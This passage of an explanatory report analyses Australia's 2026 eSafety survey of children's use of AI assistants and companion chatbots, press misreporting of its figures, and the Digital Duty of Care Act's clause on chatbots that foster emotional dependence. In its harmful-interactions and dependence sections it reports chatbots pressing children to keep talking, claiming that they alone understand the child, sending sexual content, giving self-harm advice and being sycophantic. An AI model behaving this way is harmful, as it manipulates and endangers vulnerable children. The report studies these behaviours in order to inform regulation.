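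A Federal Court penalty may be difficult to collect from a foreign company that ignores the regulator and has no staff or assets in Australia, so the pressure on app stores and search engines matters. Enforcement can still change how foreign services operate. After eSafety acted in late 2025 against three nudify services that people had used to make sexual images of schoolchildren, the services withdrew from Australia. They later relaunched under a new owner with mandatory age assurance.

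## The survey of 1,950 Australian children, published August 2026

The companies told eSafety about their safeguards, but their published answers do not show how many Australian children used their services. To find out, eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026, finishing five days before the new codes took effect. eSafety published the full results in August 2026 in *Talking to machines*.

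### Who took part

eSafety recruited the children through their parents, who belonged to an online panel run by a company called Octopus Group. Members of such a panel have signed up to receive invitations to surveys on many subjects. After the parent consented and the child agreed, the survey took between 5 and 13 minutes. Parents with several children answered about only one of them.

To make the sample resemble the population, eSafety set quotas for age, gender, state or territory, city or regional location, the relative advantage of the area, Indigenous identity and language. It then weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences. For example, 18.6% of Australian children speak a language other than English at home, but only 14.4% of the participants did, so each of those participants counted, on average, as about 1.3 children in the results.

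In its March report, eSafety called the survey "demographically representative". The weighted sample does match the population on the characteristics in the quotas, but eSafety did not draw the children at random, and a child whose parents were not on the panel had no chance of taking part. Families that match on every quota can still differ in how much time they spend online or how closely the parents watch what the children do there, and weighting cannot correct for such differences if nobody measured them.

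It is hard to tell which way this affects the results. Families who join online panels may be keener on technology than others, which would make AI use look more common than it is. But eSafety warns that children may have hidden their use of companions out of embarrassment or to keep it from a parent.

The children chose the tools they had used from a list and could add others. eSafety then classed each tool as an assistant or a companion according to its marketing, so a child who treated ChatGPT as a best friend counted as an assistant user. eSafety could have classed some tools either way. For instance, it classed Snapchat's My AI as an assistant, although The Markup had listed it among the companions that Common Sense Media tested.

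### How many children used companion chatbots

Of the children surveyed, 78% had ever used an AI assistant and 8% had ever used a companion chatbot. In the four weeks before the survey, 65% had used an assistant and 4% had used a companion. ChatGPT was the most popular assistant by a wide margin, with 70% of children having tried it. The most popular companion was Character.AI at 5%, followed by Anima AI and Chai at 2% each.

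eSafety's inquiry did not cover Anima, although far more children had used it than Nomi or Chub AI. The March report gave Chai's share as 1% rather than 2%. eSafety does not explain the change, but a result close to 1.5% could round either way after a small adjustment to the data.

Two percent of the children had used a companion meant for adults, and 3% had used Claude, an assistant whose own terms restricted it to adults. Claude was the only one of the nine assistants on eSafety's list with an adult rating, compared with six of the 11 companions.

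eSafety's estimate of 2.5 million Australians aged 10 to 17 comes from the 2021 census. Eight per cent of that is 200,000 children. If the sample had been random, the usual margin of error for that 8% would be:

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,950) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

The true share would then probably lie between 6.8% and 9.2%, or about 170,000 to 230,000 children. This formula allows only for chance, not for any difference between panel families and other families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

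Chance alone makes the estimates for the smallest services very rough. Nomi's 0.3% represents about six children. Even in a random sample, six users would be consistent with a true share of about 0.1% to 0.7%, or roughly 3,000 to 17,000 children across Australia. The survey is good evidence that few children had used Nomi, but it is too small to give a precise number.

### The misreported 79%

The survey's best-known figure is that 79% of children had used "an AI companion or AI assistant". The Commissioner cited it in eSafety's March press release, adding that most of these children had used an assistant and that 8% had used a companion. Including companions barely changes the total, because nearly all of the 79% had used an assistant.

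The Sydney Morning Herald's *The AI Chatbots ‘Entrapping’ Australian Children Through Sexual Content* (2026) reported that almost 80% of Australian children and teenagers used companion bots, which overstates the survey's result about tenfold. The article later correctly gave 79% as the share who had used a chatbot or companion. UTS reported both figures correctly three days after the article.

The Sydney Morning Herald also reported that 20% of companion users talked to one daily, but that figure covers users of either tool. eSafety did not publish a separate figure for daily companion use.

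Tama Leaver, an internet researcher, made a similar mistake with the survey's August results in an article for The Conversation (Leaver (2026), in *Who's Raising Our Children—Parents or AI?*). eSafety found that 54% of children who had used either tool had done so for personal or social reasons, but Leaver applied the figure to all Australian children and teenagers. The share of all children is about 43%.

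### Which children used companions

Boys and girls were equally likely to have used a companion chatbot, but use varied with age, mental health and sexuality. The last column of the table gives each group's margin of error, calculated with the same formula as if the sample had been random.

| Group | Children surveyed | Had used a companion | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 10–12 | 754 | 6% | 4–8% |
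| Aged 13–15 | 736 | 10% | 8–12% |
| Aged 16–17 | 460 | 9% | 6–12% |
| No disability or diagnosis | 1,447 | 7% | 6–8% |
| Diagnosed mental health condition | 150 | 17% | 11–23% |
| Heterosexual teenagers | 918 | 8% | 6–10% |
| Sexually diverse teenagers | 96 | 27% | 18–36% |

The 6% among children aged 10 to 12 is striking because none of the four services in eSafety's inquiry accepted anyone under 13.

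The figure for sexually diverse teenagers represents about 26 people. Their true rate could be well below or above 27%, but the gap between them and heterosexual teenagers is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. Another 13% of teenagers declined to answer the question about sexuality. The survey reached teenagers through a parent, and those willing to answer this question may differ from those who were not.

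eSafety suggests that sexually diverse teenagers may turn to companions because they know few people with similar experiences. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Nor can the survey show whether children with mental health conditions seek out companions, whether companions make some children unwell, or whether loneliness contributes to both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same children over time.

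The results matter for safety whatever the cause, because the children most likely to use a companion chatbot include those who may most need a good response when they write about self-harm.

### What parents knew

eSafety also asked parents which tools their child had used, then compared the answers. Among children who had used an assistant, 85% had a parent who knew they had used one. For companions, the figure was only 43%.

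One reason may be that parents know little about companions. Only 5% had used one, while 87% had used an assistant. Parents who had used an assistant were more likely to know that their child had used one (87%, compared with 55% of other parents).

The 43% figure also bears on the survey's reliability, because it means that more than half of the children who reported using a companion apparently revealed something their parent did not know. Fear of being found out therefore did not stop every child from reporting use, but the survey cannot measure how many others hid it.

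The low figure also weakens the case for relying on parents to protect children from companions.

### Personal conversations with assistants

eSafety announced the results in *From homework to heartache*, which acknowledged that "relatively few children" used dedicated companions and put more emphasis on the personal use of assistants. Half of assistant users had used one for at least one personal or social purpose, compared with 45% of companion users. The lower figure for companions surprised eSafety, which suggested that some children did not want to admit such uses or that its questions had missed some uses.

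Children who used assistants were more likely than those who used companions to seek personal advice, such as what to do in a difficult situation (46% against 28%). Companion users were more likely to use the tool for social purposes such as role play, flirting or chatting about shared interests (43% against 28%). Similar shares of companion users (23%) and assistant users (20%) had talked about their feelings or problems.

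The percentages for companions are less reliable than those for assistants. eSafety says they are based on 77 children who had used a companion for personal reasons, but in that case all of them should have reported a personal use, and only 45% did. The number is also only about half of the roughly 156 children who make up 8% of the sample. Either the description or the number may be wrong, and the percentages could easily be ten points too high or too low.

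Half of assistant users and 45% of companion users had used them for something personal, but the first group was 39% of the children surveyed and the second was less than 4%. About ten times as many children had therefore used an assistant this way as had used a companion. "Personal" is a broad category that includes asking about physical health, which might mean a question about a sprained ankle. For social purposes alone, assistants still had about six times as many users as companions.

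This supports Andrew McStay's argument that lawmakers who focus on companions are overlooking where most teenagers go to confide, but it does not show that companions are safer. In the health crises that Brewster and colleagues simulated, companions responded appropriately far less often than assistants did, so the smaller number of children who use companions may face a greater risk in each conversation.

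Many children appear to move gradually from practical to personal use. Of those who had discussed personal matters with ChatGPT, only 9% did so the first time they used it, while 34% had used it a few times before doing so and 35% many times. Leaver considers this shift important because a parent who approved a chatbot for homework may not realise what their child later talks to it about. Too few companion users answered the question for eSafety to calculate the same figures for them.

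### Harmful interactions

Twenty per cent of children who had used either tool reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The categories in the table overlap because a child could report more than one.

| Type of interaction | Share of users | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | 13% | Tried to keep the child talking (8%); suggested that it alone understood the child (5%) |
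| Hateful or unfair remarks about a group | 9% | Remarks about girls or women (5%) |
| Sexual content or nude images | 7% of teenagers | Messages about kissing or sex (4%); sexual images or videos (3%) |
| Harmful advice | 6% | Suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt the child (4%) or someone else (4%) |
| Bullying or hate towards the child | 6% | Insults or name-calling (4%) |

These experiences vary greatly in seriousness. A chatbot that "tried to keep the child talking" may have pleaded with a lonely 12-year-old not to leave, or it may have ended its answer with another question. eSafety did not establish whether teenagers had asked for the sexual content. A request would affect how to interpret their experience, but it would not excuse a service for providing such content to a child.

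The harmful advice is more worrying. Four per cent of users, about 60 children in the survey, said a chatbot had suggested that doing something harmful to themselves was acceptable. With around 2 million users nationally, the same rate would mean about 80,000 children. The question also covered anything "bad for your body", so the advice may have ranged from a crash diet to suicide.

None of these figures can be attributed to companions, because eSafety asked about assistants and companions together. Of the 1,539 children who answered, 1,522 had used an assistant, so only about 17 had used only a companion. The 20% represents about 308 children, roughly twice the number who had ever used a companion. Even if every companion user were among them, about 150 would have used only assistants. Assistants could also have been responsible for every case.

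A separate harm rate for companion users would help, but most of them had also used assistants, so eSafety would still have to ask which tool was involved in each incident.

The differences between groups also do not show whether companions are riskier. Sexually diverse teenagers used companions more than their heterosexual peers and reported more harmful interactions (31% compared with 16%), as one would expect if companions were riskier. But children with a disability also used companions more than other children, and they had a similar rate of harmful interactions.

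Only 32% of child users knew that at least some of their tools had a way to report upsetting content, and 52% were unsure whether any did. Half of those who had experienced a harmful interaction knew of a reporting option. These findings are further reason to think the companies' counts of confirmed user reports missed many incidents.

### Reported benefits

Most users (85%) said an assistant or companion had made them feel something positive at least some of the time. Three-quarters had felt informed, 62% had felt reassured or proved right, and 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted. Children with a disability were more likely than others to report feeling liked, valued or accepted (51% against 44%).

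Among children who used either tool, 12% had wanted to raise something private or embarrassing, and 10% had wanted to talk without being judged. Being able to ask without embarrassment can benefit a teenager who has a question about puberty or sexuality and no adult they trust.

Feeling reassured does not mean the advice was good. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a child with a bad plan may come away feeling "proved right". eSafety also did not separate companions from assistants when reporting either benefits or harms, and a child who felt informed had probably been using ChatGPT rather than a companion.

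Almost half of users (47%) had also felt something negative. Confusion was the most common negative feeling, at 36%, followed by annoyance, frustration or anger, at 26%. A wrong answer to a maths question could cause any of these. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that AI had a negative impact on almost half of the children surveyed, with examples such as feeling sad or unsafe, but 47% of users is only about 37% of all the children surveyed.

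### Surveys in Britain and New Zealand

A British survey later in 2026 also found that far more children used chatbots in general than used them for company. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article on an Irish online safety site. Of those who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same figure for ages 11 to 17 only, while the headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) refers to children without giving ages.

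Among the British users, 9% had turned to a chatbot of any kind, including ChatGPT, for company or someone to talk to. Australia's similar figure of 8% isn't comparable, because it counts children who had used a particular kind of product for any reason.

In Britain, 35% of child users used chatbots daily, compared with 20% in Australia. Part of the gap may reflect growth in the six months between the surveys. The Australian figure also includes children who had tried a chatbot once and given it up, which lowers the share of daily users.

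In New Zealand, the online safety organisation Netsafe and two partners surveyed 1,202 people aged 13 to 24. Netsafe's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that 2.6% used AI companions, while 30% had used AI for personal advice or emotional support. Participants volunteered, 70% were female, and about three-quarters lived in Wellington or Auckland, so the sample is less representative than the Australian one. The results still support the Australian finding that many more young people seek personal help from AI than use a dedicated companion.

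Netsafe contrasts its 2.6% with the 72% of American teenagers who had used a companion in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, and suggests that its participants' younger age may explain the difference. Age is an unlikely explanation, because 96% of Netsafe's participants were aged 13 to 17, the same range as the Americans. The definition of a companion probably matters more. A teenager who has had long personal conversations with ChatGPT might answer yes to a general question about AI companions, but eSafety would have counted them only as an assistant user.

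## The Digital Duty of Care Act of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services in general, including AI chatbots, to reduce the risk of foreseeable harm before it happens. Children confide in AI assistants as well as companion chatbots, so a law that covered only companions would miss most of those conversations. The House of Representatives added a clause on chatbots that make children emotionally dependent on them during the bill's passage.

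### From draft to law

The Australian Government first published the law as an exposure draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), on 8 September for two weeks of public comment. An independent review had already concluded that Australia's online safety framework had "not kept pace with rapid changes in the online ecosystem", according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026).

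The government introduced the bill in October, and the House passed it on the 28th. By then the government had accepted amendments from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, including the clause on emotional dependence. The opposition Coalition had said it would vote against the bill, and no party has a majority in the Senate, so the government needed votes from other senators.

The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined the bill in November. Its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covers how clear the duty is, how harm to children is defined, age checks and the regulator's investigative powers. The committee's deputy chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, was also the chief negotiator for the Greens, the minor party whose votes the government then secured in a deal on 24 November.

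The next day the Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the American network ABC News. Parliament had changed the September draft by then, so the draft's clauses are a guide to how the Act works but not its exact wording.

### What the duty requires

The September draft requires anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the bill before the Senate, a safe environment meant one in which Australians are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct", according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026).

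To decide what is reasonably practicable, a company has to weigh how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what remedies are available, and then consider the remedies' cost and effect on privacy. The test also covers what the company "ought reasonably to know", so a company could not excuse a failing filter by saying that it had never checked. In 2025, Chub AI had no error rates for its filters, and Nomi had not kept the ones it once measured.

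The draft's list of seriously harmful material includes anything that encourages suicide or self-harm, whatever the user's age. Unlike the Age-Restricted Material Codes, the new duty could therefore cover a companion that encourages a suicidal adult to self-harm.

A second list covers material and conduct harmful to children:

- pornography;
- encouragement of disordered eating;
- encouragement of hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality;
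- material that glorifies crime or encourages dangerous stunts;
- abuse, harassment or bullying;
- anything else that could seriously harm a child.

The addition of bullying is useful for regulating chatbots because the codes would not normally cover a character that told a lonely 13-year-old he was ugly and would never make friends. The draft also provides that harm can come from conduct "whether or not engaged in" by a user, so a company could not argue that an insult did not count because software wrote it.

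The part of the draft on design features fits companions less well. It names five features, all from social media, that the law treats as having negative effects on behaviour, such as personalised recommendations, endless feeds and posts that disappear after a short time. A companion's memory, declarations of affection and unprompted messages are not among them, although the communications minister could add them. One definition of an endless feed covers a feed that grows "in response to the end-user's input", which could almost describe a chat, but the phrase probably refers to scrolling.

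### Risk assessments

The law Parliament passed also requires each company to assess in writing, at least once a year, the risks its service poses in Australia (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

Under the draft, a company's assessment must cover the foreseeable risks, the content and features that cause them, and the people they may affect. The company must estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk and list its countermeasures, recording how effective it expects each one to be and the basis for that expectation.

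That last requirement would have exposed several weak answers in eSafety's inquiry. Chai, for example, rated its tools' errors as high, medium or low. In a risk assessment, it would have to explain the basis for those ratings. The Commissioner could also prescribe the metrics companies must report, such as the share of self-harm messages their filters catch.

A company must also assess the risks before making any change that could introduce new ones. If Character.AI's new owner wanted to restore open-ended chat for Australian teenagers once the duty was in force, it would first have to write down the dangers and its plan for dealing with them.

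Companies have to keep the assessments for at least six years and give them to eSafety within 30 days of a request. The clause does not require them to publish anything, and a company assessing itself may be lenient. Even so, if a company predicted in writing that a filter would work, eSafety can compare that prediction with what happened.

### Penalties and the right to sue

The draft set the maximum penalty for breaching the duty at 60,000 penalty units, twice the maximum for breaching the codes. The bill as introduced set the maximum for a corporation at A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*.

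The Greens then negotiated an increase in the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue. That is billions of dollars for the largest technology companies, but companion services are much smaller. Character.AI's revenue peaked at US$5.3 million a month, or about US$64 million a year at that rate, and 5% of that is US$3.2 million. The original maximum was worth about US$72 million, so the change would greatly reduce Character.AI's maximum penalty unless the Act keeps a fixed sum as an alternative for smaller companies.

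eSafety would also be able to act faster than under the codes, where a company normally faces a penalty only after disobeying a direction. In the draft, a breach of the duty is itself grounds for a penalty. The Commissioner can instead issue a warning or order a company to take specified steps, and ignoring such an order carries the same maximum penalty as breaching the duty.

Individuals may also be able to sue. Tina Popa, who teaches law at RMIT University, said the original framework gave people no dedicated right to compensation after harm (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). She described the new right as applying against social media companies. Aashish Srivastava of Monash University described it as a remedy when a platform violates the duty, and that description would more naturally cover chatbots.

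If it does extend to them, an Australian family in Megan Garcia's position could bring a case without waiting for eSafety. The family would probably still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

### The clause on emotional dependence

Chaney's amendment adds a type of chatbot behaviour to the law's list of harms. The amendment covers material or conduct in which a chatbot simulates emotional intimacy in a way that "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes this wording from the Guardian.

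Neither simulated intimacy nor dependence is enough on its own to breach this clause. A character can tell a 15-year-old that it enjoys their company. A pupil can also depend on ChatGPT to finish an essay, because the pupil is not depending on it as a friend.

The words "in place of human relationships" narrow the clause further. A chatbot that tells a boy nobody else understands him is much closer to what the clause describes than one that comforts him after an argument and suggests he ring his aunt, which is probably outside it. In eSafety's survey, 5% of child users said an assistant or companion had suggested something like nobody else understanding them. The characters that complained of feeling abandoned in ParentsTogether Action's tests are another likely example of what the clause describes.

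"Encourages" and "fosters" may require different evidence. A single transcript can show a character encouraging a child to stay away from friends. But a chatbot may foster dependence gradually, without any single message that looks wrong. A court will have to decide whether eSafety must show that a particular child became dependent, or only that the chatbot's behaviour tended to create dependence.

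Whether the clause covers a chatbot could also depend on the company's intention. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes the clause as applying to chatbots "designed to" simulate intimacy and encourage dependence. The wording quoted from the Guardian has no such condition. The difference matters because a model fine-tuned on conversations that users enjoyed may learn to be clingy without anyone at the company planning it.

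The measure does not stop children using chatbots, as Telecompaper points out, though some headlines called it a ban, including TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. A company has to protect children from one kind of chatbot behaviour, and it could do that by changing its characters or by keeping children out.

Whether the clause applies also depends on what a chatbot does, not on how its maker markets it. This largely addresses Andrew McStay's complaint about laws that concentrate on companion chatbots.

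eSafety's March report contains almost nothing on this subject. The regulator asked about reminders and time notices, which might limit dependence, but it did not measure dependence itself or how characters reacted when a child wanted to leave. A service could correct every fault in the March report and still have characters that discourage a child from seeing friends.

The European Commission proposed a similar rule on 17 September 2026 that would require companion chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Measuring dependence is difficult. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for a harm that may appear only over time.

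Regulators will probably start with chatbot characters that plead with a child not to go, because a 30-minute test can detect this. Such a test cannot show whether the child sees fewer friends six months later, which is harder to prove.

The clause very probably survived into the final Act, because the government had supported it in the House and the reported changes from the Greens deal concerned other matters, such as penalties. However, neither ABC News nor So mentions the clause when describing the law that passed, so their accounts do not show whether the Senate changed its wording.

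### What happens to the codes

The new law will replace the existing online codes, as The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful content law* (2026) reported, but not immediately. The September draft repeals the codes and standards on the day the new duty takes effect, 12 months after the bill receives Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns it into law.

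Some powers had begun by early December, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, so the bill had received that approval. If Parliament kept the 12-month delay, the duty will start in late November or early December 2027. Until then, the codes and standards still apply to companion chatbots.

That date may have changed. The draft also delayed the higher penalties for companies that ignore notices to remove material, but Telecompaper lists those penalties among the powers already in effect, so Parliament evidently changed at least part of the timetable.

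The other new power concerns apps and websites that people mainly use to make fake nude images. In the draft, eSafety can order an app store or search engine to remove such an app, or links to it, within 24 hours. The power would not cover an ordinary companion chatbot that sends selfies, because making fake nudes is not its main purpose.

The new law will also end the system behind the March report. *Digital duty of care*, by the law firm Mallesons, explains that the duty replaces both the Basic Online Safety Expectations and the codes. The draft repeals the whole part of the Online Safety Act that contains the Expectations and the power to send transparency notices about them. The bill had its own transparency measures, so eSafety will still be able to demand reports. It can also keep sending notices like those of October 2025 for about another year.

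The codes specify fairly precisely what a Tier 1 service must do, while the duty requires it to achieve a safe environment. Smalley reports that age checks for pornography will continue under the new law. The draft allows the Commissioner to publish guidelines on the duty but does not require her to. Without detailed guidelines, a small company could find the new law harder to follow than the old one.

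### Test accounts, company data and inspection

eSafety did not verify the companies' answers for its March report, and in November 2026 the Commissioner called for direct technical scrutiny of companies' systems. The bill before the Senate went some way towards this. Among its main provisions, the Senate committee lists compliance and investigative powers, "data access schemes" and "sock puppet identities".

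A sock puppet is an account in a false name. A tester who registers as a 13-year-old can see what the service shows a 13-year-old, which the company's own description may not reveal. Raffaele Ciriello did something similar when he opened a Nomi account with a disposable email address. A legal basis for such accounts matters because companies' terms often forbid them. Testing for the worst material is also legally risky because sexual text about a child is CSEA material in Australia, even if a researcher obtained it to expose a fault.

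A data access scheme gives outsiders a regulated way to study information a company holds. Inspection goes further, because an investigator can look at how the company has set up its models and filters. Each kind of evidence could answer different questions that the March report left open.

| Open question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a message that hints at suicide lead to a crisis line? | Repeated conversations from test accounts |
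| Can a child who was refused entry sign up again with another birth date? | Test accounts |
| What share of messages passes through a working filter? | Counts from company records |
| How many children's accounts has a company found and closed? | Account records |
| Which of a company's models have output checks? | Inspection of the system |

Inspection would also have resolved the contradiction in eSafety's figures for Nomi's output checks.

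An adult using a test account cannot find out whether a 15-year-old's selfie would pass a face check. Testers would also learn little about rare failures from a few conversations, so they would need to run the same scenarios many times. Company records cover far more conversations, but they include some of the most private things users have ever written. For most of the questions in the table, counts would be enough, and nobody outside the company would need to read a child's messages.

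The new research provisions come too late to help check much of what the companies said about 2025. The draft's immediate changes mainly concerned takedown notices and the disclosure of information, so the research provisions probably take effect with the duty in late 2027. By then, a company may have replaced the models it described to eSafety and deleted the relevant records. The provisions will be more useful for checking the companies' next set of answers.

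### The case for a general duty

Supporters argue that companies should have to find dangers themselves instead of waiting for a regulator to list them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Parliament that the law protects children by "placing the onus on the tech platforms".

The codes do not cover the emotional manipulation that ParentsTogether Action recorded from companion chatbots on Character.AI. Under a general duty, a company that learned of those findings would have to consider them at once rather than wait for a new code.

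Albanese also used companions to argue for action. According to Bot Mutiny, he said in a speech the night before the House vote that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call" for members of parliament. Such stories are a reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence of how common dependence is. Few children in eSafety's survey had used a companion, and the survey did not measure dependence.

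Some critics thought the draft did too little. A September commentary from UTS (2026) objected that in practice it would not cover risks to democracy, media freedom or fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, which European law does address. Those gaps have little to do with companion chatbots, but they make it harder to argue that the law is a general instrument of censorship.

### Objections and replies

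Opponents objected mainly to the Act's vague wording. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that "vaguely defined ‘harms’" and such large penalties would together push platforms to censor lawful speech. Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) also reported criticism from free speech advocates.

The draft gives companies some protection, because it requires only what is reasonably practicable and lists what to consider. The communications minister, Anika Wells, defended one disputed phrase about hostile attitudes towards women. She said it was "not about disagreeing with feminism" but about protecting children from content that promotes hatred and violence.

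For companion chatbots, Brat's objection is strongest against the clause on dependence. No company can yet say with confidence how much warmth is too much. A cautious company may make its characters cold towards children or stop serving children, which would be a loss for teenagers who find chatbots comforting. The clause is easier to apply to the worst cases, such as a character that tells a child to keep secrets from their parents or to give up their friends. Guidelines with worked examples would help with less clear cases.

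The Coalition made a broader argument about political power. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party objected that the draft had inadequate safeguards for free speech and journalism and left too much to the minister. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, later called the bill a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. If the duty starts in late 2027, it may have been in force for only a few months by the election.

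Under the draft, the minister can add to both lists of harms. She must first seek and consider the Commissioner's advice, but she does not have to follow it. The bill also excluded some material from the definitions of harm, and the Senate committee considered public health, public interest and religious material when it discussed these exclusions. An exclusion for health information could matter when a chatbot answers a teenager's honest question about drugs.

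Albanese replied that the law gives Australians more control over what they see by letting them choose their feeds, instead of "someone in the United States deciding". This addresses social media, but it does not help an adult who uses Chai to write violent fiction and worries that the company will tighten its filters to be safe. The draft exempts lawful private communication if it is "solely between consenting adults". A chatbot is not an adult, so people who write such fiction with one cannot rely on the exemption, although this does not make the fiction unlawful.

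The fear of political censorship has little bearing on children's use of companion chatbots, because a company that stops a character from flirting with a 12-year-old does not suppress anyone's opinion.

Privacy is a harder problem because a company that wants to detect dependence might have to track how often a child talks to a character, at what hours, and whether the child still mentions friends. That would mean closer surveillance of the children the law is meant to protect. The draft lets companies consider privacy, including whether a measure's effect on it would be "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. According to So, the final law includes improved privacy safeguards.

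A company can also avoid some of this monitoring through design. Without analysing anyone's friendships, it can train characters not to beg users to stay and turn off unprompted messages on children's accounts.

Businesses also worried about the cost of compliance. Wells replied that the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café or bookkeeper with a website. Nomi's developer is small, but a service that offers romantic conversation without a robust age check is not low-risk. Companies like it will probably have to choose between paying for safeguards and leaving Australia, as they do under the codes.
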